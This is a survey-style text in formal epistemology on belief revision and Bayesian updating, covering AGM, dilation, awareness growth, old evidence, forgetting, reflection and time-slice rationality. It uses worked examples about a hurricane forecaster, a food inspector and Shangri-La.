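The second forecaster still loses her belief under this smaller change. When she hears about the power cut, she raises her credence in it from 55% to 75%. Her credences in the three possibilities in the table become about 41%, 25% and 34%, so her credence in Florida is 66%, which is below the threshold. She now believes only that the power is out and what follows from that.

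Flaminio and colleagues show that if someone gains a new belief by their method and ends up with closed beliefs, her strongest belief is the news itself, and she keeps an earlier belief only if the news entails it. They describe this condition as very drastic. A person who revises in this way must usually choose between having closed beliefs and keeping what she already believed.

Their 2026 method uses the stability rule instead of a fixed threshold. Delgrande and his co-authors had asked how much to raise the credence in the news so that the stability rule agrees with AGM. In the example where "Panama City" begins at 50%, no amount works, because "Florida" isn't stable when its credence is below 75%, and once its credence is above 75%, "Panama City" is already stable too.

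The new method raises her credence in "Florida" to 87.5%, halfway between 75% and 100%, and has her believe "Panama City" with a credence of about 58%. It works for any consistent news, but in general it violates inclusion and superexpansion.

### Reasoning from beliefs

People also seem to reason from beliefs to credences, by taking what they believe for granted and working out the consequences. Someone who believes that the storm missed Biloxi might leave Biloxi out of her calculations. Her credences in the other three towns then become about 63%, 21% and 16%, as if she had conditionalised on "not Biloxi".

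This would explain why people have beliefs as well as credences. Jackson cites Julia Staffel's suggestion that beliefs let people with limited minds ignore small chances of error. But the simplification has to be temporary. When the forecaster decides whether to send a warning to Biloxi, she must take her 5% credence into account, because a false alarm does much less harm than an unexpected hurricane.

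Ignoring these possibilities may not save much effort. Staffel herself pointed out in 2019 that updating this way, which she calls pseudo-conditionalisation, is as computationally intractable as conditionalising exactly. For example, thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, and taking one answer for granted still leaves more than 500 million.

Kinney's (2025) *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* argues that beliefs about which propositions influence which others can save effort. If thirty yes-or-no questions fall into ten unrelated groups of three, a person needs to consider only eight combinations of answers for each group, or eighty in all. Kinney uses such beliefs to give a computationally tractable version of pseudo-conditionalisation.

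This is a good reason to have some all-or-nothing beliefs, such as the belief that the lottery has nothing to do with the storm. That belief saves a great deal of work, as long as it is true. The kind of belief we started with, such as "the storm hit Florida", saves little.

### Sets of credences

People often have no exact credence in a proposition. Some philosophers and statisticians represent such a person by a set of credence functions instead of a single one. When she learns something, she conditionalises every member of the set.

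This can have a strange effect called dilation. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and hides the result. You are exactly 50% confident that it landed heads. You know nothing about whether a certain foreign port is open, so your credences in that range from 0% to 100%. You regard the coin and the port as independent. Your friend knows about both, and tells you one of two things:

- Either the coin landed heads and the port is open, or it landed tails and the port is closed.
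- Either the coin landed heads and the port is closed, or it landed tails and the port is open.

If you hear the first remark, each member of your set now assigns heads the same probability it assigned to the port being open, such as 20% or 90%. Your credence in heads has spread from exactly 50% to a range from 0% to 100%. The second remark would have had the same effect. Dilation occurs when every answer you might get to some question would widen your range of credences in a proposition.

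It also conflicts with the idea that free information never makes you worse off. Suppose you accept a bet only if it has positive expected value on every credence function in your set. You would accept a bet on heads at slightly better than even odds now but refuse it after hearing either remark, so you might prefer not to hear what your friend has to say.

In December 2025, Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos showed in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* that dilation also causes problems for AGM. They describe a person by the bets she accepts and translate AGM's postulates into this setting. One of their examples has four outcomes, which could be our four towns. The forecaster's only opinion is that the storm is at least as likely to have hit Pensacola or Biloxi as it is to have hit Panama City or Mobile. Her set contains every credence function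 that agrees with this.

She then learns "Florida". The news is compatible with her opinion, so the counterpart of preservation requires her to keep the opinion and add the news. She should then think Pensacola at least as likely as Panama City. But one member of her set gives 50% each to Panama City and Biloxi, and conditionalising it on "Florida" raises Panama City to 100%. Another member gives Pensacola 100%. Conditionalising the whole set therefore leaves her with no opinion about which Florida town the storm hit. Learning "not Florida" would have left her just as undecided between Mobile and Biloxi.

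The counterpart of subexpansion also fails, because preservation is a special case of it. Coussement and colleagues attribute both failures to the loss of precision that conditioning can cause. Their rule satisfies the other postulates, and all of them if the person has exact credences. In that case, news is compatible with the bets she accepts only if she was already certain of it, so preservation is a very weak requirement.

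## New possibilities and newly noticed connections

Every rule so far starts from a fixed set of possibilities. The forecaster considers four towns the storm might have hit, and news changes her credence in each. Suppose it now occurs to her that the storm might have hit New Orleans instead. She has received no news, but her credences in the four towns already sum to 100%, which leaves none for New Orleans.

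Philosophers call this kind of change awareness growth. A similar puzzle arises when someone notices a connection between things she has known for years.

### Splitting possibilities and adding new ones

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, separate two kinds of awareness growth. In refinement, a person splits a possibility into finer ones. The forecaster might realise that the storm could have arrived at high or low tide, so that each town becomes two possibilities. In expansion, she adds a possibility that lies outside all the ones she had considered, such as New Orleans. Her credences might change like this:

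| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | |
| Refinement (high tide + low tide) | 36% + 24% | 12% + 8% | 9% + 6% | 3% + 2% | |
| Expansion | 54% | 18% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 10% |

Conditionalisation can't produce either change, because it only removes possibilities and rescales the rest. Pretending that she had given New Orleans a credence of zero all along wouldn't help, since conditionalising never raises a credence from zero.

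In both cases the ratios between the four towns stay the same. This looks sensible, and several philosophers and economists have proposed it as a rule.

### A student hears of a new theory

In 1992 the philosopher John Earman gave an example that shows why some such rule seems necessary. A physics student starts a course on general relativity. Before she hears any details, she learns that the theory, together with some auxiliary assumptions, entails an old observation about Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory doesn't entail. She forms a credence in general relativity and lowers her credence in Newton's theory, and both responses seem right.

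As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the main problem is the change in her credence in Newton's theory rather than the new credence, since conditionalisation governs changes in credence and not first opinions. To get this change by conditionalising on the fact about Mercury and general relativity, she would need an earlier credence below 1 in that fact. She had none, because she was certain of the fact from the moment she first considered it.

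If conditionalisation applies only to plans, she hasn't broken it, since she had no plan for learning about a theory she had never heard of. But this doesn't explain why her credence in the old theory should fall.

Abner Shimony and Wesley Salmon suggested an explanation. People rarely think they have considered every possible theory, so their credences are really conditional on the truth being among the theories considered so far. Suppose someone's credences in two old theories are in the ratio 1 to 2. She then thinks of a third and gives it a weight of x, so the ratios become

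1 : 2 : x.

Her credence in the first theory falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + x), and her credence in the second falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + x). If x is 1, they fall to 1/4 and 1/2. Both fall because she now gives some credence to a new theory, but she still considers the second theory twice as likely as the first.

Earman objected that we need unconditional credences to make decisions. One reply is that we usually make decisions under simplifying assumptions. Doing so seems fine when sending a relief truck, but not when the main danger is something nobody has thought of.

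### None of the above

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn the suggestion into a full theory. In their example, a food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the restaurant takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all five test positive.

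The chance of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen takes precautions, and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if it doesn't. If she began with equal credences, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is unsafe. But the result was very unlikely on either hypothesis, so she thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

To make room for such ideas, Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". They give it positive credence but don't specify how much. The inspector normally ignores it and works with credences conditional on her explicit hypotheses. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes it out of the catch-all, decides what prior it should have had, and updates that prior on the evidence she already has.

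If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as an unsafe kitchen. Her credence in an unsafe kitchen falls from nearly 100% to about 0.03%, although the ratio between the two original hypotheses hasn't changed.

This is clearly the right conclusion, but the method is risky. The inspector chooses the new hypothesis and its prior after seeing the data, so she could keep inventing hypotheses that fit. Under suitable conditions, conditionalisers are guaranteed that their predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because an endless series of false hypotheses could each fit the data so far. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by no longer giving new hypotheses credit for fitting old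 data, but that credit was the inspector's reason to suspect the strips.

The catch-all is also controversial. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "something else" is well defined for a person who can't describe the larger set of possibilities it belongs to. Chloé de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) and thinks rationality requires people to have catch-alls. On this view, every expansion is a refinement, since New Orleans, for example, was always part of "somewhere else".

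Economists have also modelled people who suspect they are missing something. Karni and Vierø (2016) represent a person's beliefs about how likely she is to discover consequences she can't yet imagine. In the main model of *Unintended Consequences* (2026), by contrast, a person is always certain that the true causal model is among those she is considering, even after repeated surprises have made her abandon earlier beliefs. The paper then adds a version in which she knows she may be overlooking models but doesn't know which.

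### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Their "reverse Bayesianism" requires the ratio between a person's credences in any two of her old, mutually exclusive possibilities to stay the same:

c_new(A) / c_new(B) = c_old(A) / c_old(B).

If the forecaster follows this rule after thinking of New Orleans, she can recover her old credences by conditionalising on "not New Orleans".

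Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from assumptions about preferences, centrally that a person's ranking of lotteries (gambles with known odds) doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule doesn't fully determine her new credences, since it doesn't settle how much to give New Orleans or how to divide Panama City's 60% between high and low tide. They propose a further assumption to narrow the choice. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities.

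### When the new idea favours an old possibility

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You should now think an affair less likely compared with friendship, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio between those two credences to stay the same.

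Refinement can have the same effect. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and give each 50%. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or hard to follow. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so you are 80% confident that it is easy. You also associate easy language with thrillers, and give "thriller" 70% if the language is easy and 30% if it is hard. Your credence in a thriller should then be

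0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A defender of the rule might reply that you already knew about the owner's tastes and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have inferred this until you thought about the language, which connects the owner's tastes to the film being a thriller.

Another reply is that you first became aware of the new distinction and kept the old ratios, and then learned something that changed them. But nothing happened after the idea occurred to you, so it is hard to say what you learned in the second step.

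Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, that a person's old credences should equal her new credences conditional on the possibilities she used to regard as exhaustive. For the forecaster, this condition is "one of the four towns". But in a refinement the old possibilities are still exhaustive, so every old credence would have to stay the same, and the film is again a counterexample. They conclude that there is no general rule for what to hold fixed, and that the ratio of her credences in two possibilities should stay the same when the new idea is irrelevant to the comparison between them. This is plausible, but we have to judge relevance case by case.

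How someone becomes aware of a new possibility can matter too. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that one could object to using reverse Bayesianism in games because another player may have raised the possibility for strategic reasons. If a seller mentions a danger you hadn't thought of, you may learn something from her choice to mention it. The paper therefore applies the rule only to possibilities that the newly aware player can't rule out.

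### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two cases that look the same formally but seem to need different responses.

In the first case, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give 50% each to Bob and the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 50% each to heads and to the lion. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

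| | First possibility | Second possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, before | Landlord 1/2 | Bob 1/2 | |
| Singer, after | Landlord 1/3 | Bob 1/3 | Other tenant 1/3 |
| Coin, before | Heads 1/2 | Lion 1/2 | |
| Coin, after | Heads 1/2 | Lion 1/4 | Stonehenge 1/4 |

The exact numbers could differ, but the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, which makes it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. In the coin case, heads and tails should stay equally likely, so only the lion loses credence. If we required both kinds of ratio to stay the same, the new possibility would have to get zero credence.

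Mahtani concludes that no rule based only on a person's credences in the possibilities she was aware of can handle both cases. She thinks we also have attitudes to possibilities we have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts something that reveals he is another tenant. If this is your first visit to what looks like shared housing, you will be mildly surprised. If you have often stayed in the flat and know both men well, you will be astonished. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either situation, so something else about your state of mind must explain the difference.

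On one version of her view, you had a credence in the other tenant all along. If some evidence, such as an unfamiliar voice, brought him to mind, you can conditionalise on it. But if the idea occurred to you without new evidence, conditionalisation implies that none of your credences should change.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies that a person's set of possibilities changes first, and that she then extends her credences to the new set. Roussos thinks Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

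Another, simpler difference between the cases is your reason for assigning 50%. You gave heads 50% because the coin is fair, which has nothing to do with the designs on the other side. But you gave Bob 50% because you could think of only two people who might be singing, and that is no longer true once you think of a third.

### What could justify a rule?

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew finds that the usual arguments for conditionalisation support different rules for awareness growth.

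The arguments from better decisions and expected accuracy use a person's prior to evaluate her plans. To evaluate plans for awareness growth this way, the forecaster would need credences about which new possibilities will occur to her. But she can't wonder whether she will think of New Orleans without already thinking of it, so these arguments place no limits on how she responds when she does think of it.

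The betting and dominance arguments require your prior to be a weighted average of the credences you might move to. Almost any response can meet this condition. Suppose you give 50% each to your friend Jan being on the left and on the right. You plan to lower your credence in "left" to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of conservative. Neither change makes much sense, but the plan meets the condition because 5/12 and 7/12 average out to 1/2.

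Gallow's argument, which uses the prior to evaluate new credences directly, implies that a person should keep all her old credences after a refinement. It implies nothing about expansion, because the old possibilities are no longer exhaustive and she can't use her prior to calculate expected values.

Pettigrew thinks this is too strict for refinement. Suppose you give 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, because you know nothing about how common these views are. You then discover that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four views, which raises your credence that Jan is a liberal to 1/2. One might object that the two new views are only subcategories, but Pettigrew replies that the levels of a political classification don't show how many people hold each view. The number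 of categories doesn't show this either, though, and it was the only reason for changing your credence.

Pettigrew's more general point, that a prior guides a person only while she still accepts it, is stronger. A new possibility can make her stop accepting it, which tends to happen when she realises that she would have started with different credences if she had thought of the possibility earlier. The effect is usually limited, so learning about a new political position might undermine her opinions about Jan's politics, but not her opinions about how many white rhinos are left. Pettigrew thinks no norm determines when a person should stop accepting her prior, so rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than responses to evidence.

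Philosophers who think that evidence always determines a single rational set of credences can avoid this conclusion. On their view, the forecaster should adopt the credences about the five towns that her evidence supports, whatever she thought before.

Schipper (2025) models a person who isn't quite sure of her prior. She has credences over several possible priors and uses the most probable one. When her awareness grows, she updates each prior, and her credences over them, by reverse Bayesianism. A different prior may then become the most probable, so she may seem to an observer to violate the rule. This preserves reverse Bayesianism in a sense, but it no longer guarantees that the ratios between the probabilities she uses will stay the same.

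### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

In 1915, Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed the rate at which the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Newton's theory didn't entail this rate. Einstein rightly became more confident in his theory, although he had made no new observations.

This is the problem of old evidence. If E is the fact about Mercury and H is general relativity, Einstein's credence in E was already 1, so

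c(H | E) = c(H and E) / c(E) = c(H).

Conditionalising on E would have changed nothing. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980 against the view that evidence confirms a theory only if conditionalising on it would raise one's credence in the theory. Earman used it as an objection to conditionalisation itself. If the rule requires people to keep their credences unchanged when they have no new evidence, Einstein broke it. If the rule doesn't apply in such cases, it also allows people to change their minds for no reason.

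In 1983 Garber, Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto suggested that Einstein did learn a logical fact, which is that his theory, with suitable auxiliary assumptions, entails the data about Mercury. Call this fact L. Suppose his credence in general relativity was 20%, and he thought L was 90% likely if the theory was true and 40% likely if it was false. His credence in L was then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, and conditionalising on L raises his credence in the theory to 0.18/0.5, or 36%.

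But L is a truth of logic, so the probability rules require a credence of 1 in it, not 0.5. Garber therefore relaxed this requirement to let a person be uncertain about logic. Van Fraassen argued in 1988 that this conflicts with the rest of the proposal, which still relies on her credences obeying the probability rules.

We want to know how Einstein should have responded to his calculation. An ideal thinker would never have needed to make it, so it doesn't help to reply that the rules describe an ideal that people can only approach.

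The proposal also depends on Einstein's prior credences. In the example, learning L raised his credence in his theory only because he thought L was more likely if the theory was true, and critics have questioned the assumptions about priors that such solutions need. The proposal also doesn't help Earman's student, who was certain of L from the start.

Wenmackers and Romeijn can explain the student's response without assuming that she was ever uncertain about logic. She gives general relativity the prior it would have had before the evidence about Mercury, and then counts that evidence in its favour, as the food inspector did with her five tests. Einstein's case is harder because he had the theory before he worked out what it entailed about Mercury. Mahtani points out that someone can also consider three propositions for years before realising how they are related, and then reasonably change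 her credences. She has gained neither new evidence nor a new possibility, so a rule for awareness growth doesn't apply to her either.

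## Forgetting, duplication and whether the past binds the present

Sometimes a person should become less sure of something even though she has received no evidence against it and thought of no new possibility. In 2003 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a traveller on her way to Shangri-La, whose guardians toss a fair coin to choose her route. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and as she enters the city the guardians replace her memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. She knows the arrangement, and the coin lands heads.

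On the mountain road she can see the mountains, so she is certain of her route. In the city, she should be only 50% confident that she came that way, because she would seem to remember the mountains whichever way the coin had landed. Yet she has not forgotten anything, since the guardians tamper only with the memories of travellers who come by sea.

Conditionalisation can't produce this drop, because it never lowers a credence of 1. Hedden adds in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the problem doesn't depend on certainty. If she had been 99% confident on the road, she would still learn nothing in the city that bears on her route, so the rule would keep her at 99%.

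One could object that she really does remember the mountains, and so still knows how she came. Hedden replies that the coin could easily have landed tails, and she would then have held the same belief falsely, so her belief doesn't seem to be knowledge.

Ordinary forgetting raises the same difficulty. You are certain that you had cereal this morning. In ten years you won't remember, but you probably won't have learned any evidence that you didn't, so conditionalisation would require you to stay certain.

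### Losing a certainty

Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, offers a rule for such cases, called Generalized Conditionalization. Take any two times. Let A be everything the person was certain of only at the earlier time, and B everything she is certain of only at the later one. Then, as long as neither side conditions on something with credence zero,

c_earlier(X | B) = c_later(X | A).

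Let A be everything an agent was certain of only at the earlier time, and B everything she is certain of only at the later time. The rule requires her earlier credences conditional on B to equal her later credences conditional on A. If she has gained certainties and lost none, A is trivial and the rule is ordinary conditionalisation. If she has only lost certainties, B is trivial and the rule is conditionalisation in reverse, so her earlier credences must equal her later credences conditional on what she has lost.

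Suppose the forecaster learns "Florida", moves to 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola, and later forgets the call completely. From her credences just after the call, we can infer only that, given Florida, she should still favour Panama City by 3 to 1. But she is now certain of the same things as before the call, so her credences should be the same as they were then, and she returns to 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%.

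The same reasoning applies to the traveller. Comparing her credences in the city with those she had on the mountain road shows only that, supposing she came by the mountains, she should be certain that she did, which is trivial. But before she set out, her credence that she would go by the mountains was 1/2. Since then she has become certain only that she is in the city with a memory of the mountains, which she expected whichever route she took. So her credence that she came by the mountains should be 1/2 again.

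These answers seem right, but they come from comparing the traveller with herself before the journey and ignoring what she knew on the way. Titelbaum notes that applying the rule raises the question of why people should coordinate their opinions over time at all.

The Sleeping Beauty problem tests conditionalisation with a belief about what day it is. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, using a drug to make her forget the first waking. How confident of heads should she be when she wakes? David Lewis answered 1/2, because she was certain to wake either way and so has learned nothing relevant. Adam Elga answered 1/3. He argued that the coin could just as well be tossed on Monday night, in which case Beauty should give heads 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday,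 because the toss is still to come. "Monday and heads" is therefore as likely as "Monday and tails", which is as likely as "Tuesday and tails", so each gets 1/3. This answer is more popular, but it means that her credence in heads falls after an experience she fully expected. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2, arguing that we should count experiments, not awakenings. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but heads still comes up half the time. On Zhang's view, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 if the coin was tossed on Sunday, but should give heads 1/2 if the toss is still to come. That is a large difference, given that the timing of the toss doesn't affect when she wakes. Conditionalisation doesn't settle the matter, because the standard rule is for propositions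 whose truth doesn't change over time, unlike "today is Monday".

### Trusting one's later self

Shangri-La also causes trouble for van Fraassen's reflection principle, which he proposed in 1984:

c_now(X | my later credence in X will be n) = n.

If someone is certain what she will later think, the principle requires her to think it already. This is often sensible. For example, if you know that you will be optimistic about your health once you have read your blood test results, you should be optimistic now.

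But the principle fails when you have reason to distrust your later opinion. Someone who expects to get drunk tonight and feel sure she can drive shouldn't conclude now that she will be able to. Someone with a bowl of cereal in front of her shouldn't doubt that it is there just because she will have forgotten it in ten years. The traveller on the mountain road knows she will soon be 50% confident of her route, but she should be certain of it while she can see the mountains.

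The usual repair makes an exception for people who expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. Hedden accepts the repaired principle but thinks it is only part of a more general one, that you should defer to any opinion better informed than your own, whoever holds it. This includes your past self's opinion about what you ate ten years ago and a meteorologist's opinion about tomorrow's rain.

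Van Fraassen's Dutch strategy for reflection uses the same bets as the one for conditionalisation, with "my later credence in X will be n" in place of the evidence. Some philosophers have concluded that Dutch strategies prove nothing, because the person who expects to be drunk is plainly sensible. Briggs thinks the important distinction is between Dutch books that reveal incoherence and those that reveal only self-doubt, and that it doesn't depend on when the bets take place. The drinker distrusts the judgement she will have at midnight, but she isn't contradicting herself.

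Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, also denies that reflection is a requirement, but holds that under suitable conditions it is irrational to make a change that violates reflection. On this view, it can be rational to foresee such a change even when making it would be irrational. Maher treats conditionalisation and Jeffrey's rule as special cases of this principle, and so as requirements only under those conditions.

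*Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditionalising within some larger set of possibilities exactly when it satisfies a generalised form of reflection. The traveller's shift from the start of the journey to the city meets this condition, because her credence in the mountains is 1/2 at both times, but her shift from the road to the city does not.

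### The time-slice view

Some philosophers conclude from cases like Shangri-La that earlier credences have no authority of their own. Hedden and Sarah Moss defend the time-slice view, on which what it is rational to think at a time depends only on one's states at that time. Hedden's version combines two theses:

- Synchronicity: the attitudes you ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times.
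- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The past can still matter indirectly. If you saw the storm come ashore and remember it, your present memory is evidence.

Hedden argues for Synchronicity from a mild form of internalism. On his view, being rational means thinking sensibly given your perspective, which consists of your present mental states. A past opinion that has left no trace in those states is outside your perspective, so it doesn't affect what is rational for you to believe now. Hedden points out that even Williamson, whom few people would call an internalist, could accept this argument, since he takes evidence to be knowledge and counts knowledge as a mental state.

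The other argument, which supports both theses, comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine in New York destroys the body of a woman called Pre and creates two exact duplicates of her, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Suppose Lefty then learns something new. Hedden thinks we can work out what Lefty should believe from her evidence alone. But conditionalisation connects her credences to Pre's only if she is Pre, so we would have to settle whether she is before we could apply it.

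A defender of conditionalisation could replace identity with psychological continuity, which holds between Pre and both duplicates. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how the formula could allow for that. He also finds it unclear why continuity with an earlier thinker should affect what Lefty ought to believe about, say, physics, since it isn't evidence about physics.

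In 2000 Christensen raised a related question. Suppose you know your credences from yesterday and those of two other people whose judgement is as good as yours. Why should you update from your own old credences instead of from theirs or a mixture of all three? The fact that an opinion used to be yours doesn't make it more likely to be accurate.

Hedden, much like Christensen, rejects Dutch strategies because two people can lose money together without either being irrational. Hedden compares a person's earlier and later selves to the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma.

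### A fixed starting point

The time-slice view has to explain what is wrong with Fickle Frank, a physicist in one of Hedden's examples. Frank changes his mind about the right interpretation of quantum mechanics four times between breakfast and tea without any new evidence, yet he may be perfectly coherent at each moment.

Hedden's answer is to replace conditionalisation with a version of the ur-prior rule, which concerns only one time. Let P be the ur-prior, the starting credences that represent how plausible each proposition is before any evidence. If E is a person's total evidence at time t, her credences at t should be

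c_t(X) = P(X | E).

If her evidence only grows, the result is the same as conditionalising step by step. In Shangri-La, the traveller's evidence is the set-up and a memory of the mountains, and P conditional on these gives her route a probability of 1/2. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a forum post, similarly argues that Arntzenius's cases don't require us to change beliefs except by conditionalising on evidence.

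But this rule lets Frank use one ur-prior at breakfast and another at lunch. If we required him to keep the same one, what he should believe now would again depend on which one he used earlier. Hedden therefore accepts Uniqueness, the claim that any body of total evidence permits only one rational response. On this view, only one ur-prior is correct, and at most one of Frank's four opinions can be the right response to his evidence.

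Many philosophers find Uniqueness hard to believe, since reasonable jurors often disagree after hearing the same case. Hedden replies that jurors have different background knowledge, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being foolish. Hedden also argues that if several ur-priors were permissible, our opinions would be arbitrary, since I would hold mine instead of yours only because of an accident in my history.

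Nobody has found a formula that determines which ur-prior is correct. Simplicity and explanatory power both seem to count in a theory's favour, but they can conflict. Hedden suggests that a person should adopt a set of ur-priors, one for each reasonable way of weighing such values, and conditionalise them all. This makes Uniqueness more plausible, but it introduces dilation and the other problems with sets of credences.

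Someone who rejects Uniqueness could instead adopt the norm that it is irrational at any time to be disposed to abandon one's credences without a reason. But as Hedden admits, people sometimes don't act as they are disposed to, so this norm would occasionally allow an actual change like Frank's.

Meacham has described another substitute, which he offers as an option for internalists. A person averages what her earlier credences would recommend, weighted by how likely she now thinks it is that she had them:

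c_new(X) = Σ c_new(my earlier credences were p_i) × p_i(X | E).

Suppose the forecaster learns "Florida" but can't quite remember her prior. She thinks it equally likely that she had her usual prior, which would lead to a credence of 75% in Panama City, and that she had one giving every town 25%, which would lead to 50%. Her new credence in Panama City should be the average, 62.5%.

Cassell, in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, argues that both substitutes fail. Hedden's rule counts memories as part of a person's total evidence. Suppose you remember that a bird looked blue to you a moment ago, but now it doesn't. Your evidence seems to include both "the bird is blue" and "the bird is not blue", and nobody can conditionalise on a contradiction. Meacham's rule gives no result for someone who has no opinion about her earlier credences. It also differs from conditionalisation when she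 is certain of them but wrong. If the forecaster were wrongly certain that her prior had been even, Meacham's rule would have her give Panama City 50%, whereas conditionalisation would give it 75%.

Cassell's replacement keeps Hedden's ur-prior but lets a person weigh conflicting evidence by how reliable she now thinks its sources were. If you are three times as confident in your earlier look at the bird as in your present one, "blue" gets a weight of 75% and "not blue" gets 25%. You then average over the two, as in Jeffrey's rule:

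c(X) = 0.75 × P(X | blue) + 0.25 × P(X | not blue).

Hedden could say instead that your evidence is only that the bird looked blue and now doesn't, which involves no contradiction. Cassell objects that an updating rule shouldn't depend on a particular theory of evidence, but this seems a minor drawback if the theory is plausible on other grounds. The criticism of Meacham's rule is also less damaging than it looks, because a time-slice theorist will think that 50% is the right answer for a forecaster who cannot know what her prior was.

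### Discarded evidence and interrupted reasoning

Carr (2015) objects in *Don't Stop Believing* that the time-slice view permits people to throw evidence away. Suppose a man firmly believes that capital punishment deters crime. He reads a study with evidence against this, and his mind soon discards it, leaving no trace. His opinion then fits the evidence he has left, so he meets the time-slice view's requirements. Yet discarding evidence in this way is a standard example of irrationality. He didn't choose to discard the study, but that doesn't excuse him, because people don't choose their biases either.

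Carr agrees that people can't help forgetting, but denies that this makes forgetting ideal. Nobody can believe all the consequences of her beliefs either, but we don't usually conclude that logic sets no standard. Carr compares norms of rationality to traffic law. You shouldn't get a speeding ticket, but if you get one, you should pay it. Similarly, you should be coherent both over time and at each time, but if you can't manage both, you should at least be coherent now.

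Christensen described a case where losing information seems reasonable. A "credence downloader" lets you replace your opinions on a topic with those of someone who knows more about it, though you know a few things she doesn't. In Carr's example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 75% chance of heads. You learn that it landed heads, while your colleague learns which kind of coin it is but not how it landed. Using the Brier score over the four combinations of coin type and outcome, you expect a penalty of 0.48 if you keep your credences and 0.275 if you adopt hers. But if you adopt hers, you are no longer certain that the coin landed heads, which violates conditionalisation.

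Carr sees two ways to respond, neither of which requires giving up diachronic norms altogether. We can say that norms for belief don't cover actions such as using the downloader, just as they don't require us to read all of Wikipedia. Or we can weaken the diachronic norm so that it permits such trades.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts most of what Hedden says about single moments but denies that it rules out norms that apply over time. Zeno argued that an arrow never moves, because at each instant it only occupies its own space. He wrongly assumed that whatever happens over a period must also happen at some instant in it. The order "Don't move!" is another counterexample to that assumption, since a person can break it over a period but not at an instant. Similarly, even if present mental states fix what a person ought to believe at each moment, there may be further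 norms for the processes that lead her from one state to another, such as reasoning, which the next section discusses.

The view that norms apply to causal processes also answers Hedden's worry about continuity. Conditionalisation compares two sets of credences and ignores what caused the change, so someone could satisfy it through a lucky series of lightning strikes to the head. The causal view explains why only causally connected states matter, and it doesn't require us to decide whether Lefty is the same person as Pre.

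Podgorski describes a case in which judging a belief by your present evidence seems to give the wrong answer. Minnie promises to come to a party. She enjoys breaking promises, but she is superstitious and always keeps those she makes on the 13th of the month. Today is the 13th, so you start to conclude that she will come. Forming a belief takes a moment, and at the instant you finish, you forget the date. Your evidence then supports the view that she won't come, but it would have been bizarre to reason towards that conclusion while you still knew the date. A time-slice theorist can answer that the belief was sensible to form and that you should drop it at once. But a theorist who says this accepts that we can assess how you formed the belief separately from whether your evidence supports it when you first hold it.

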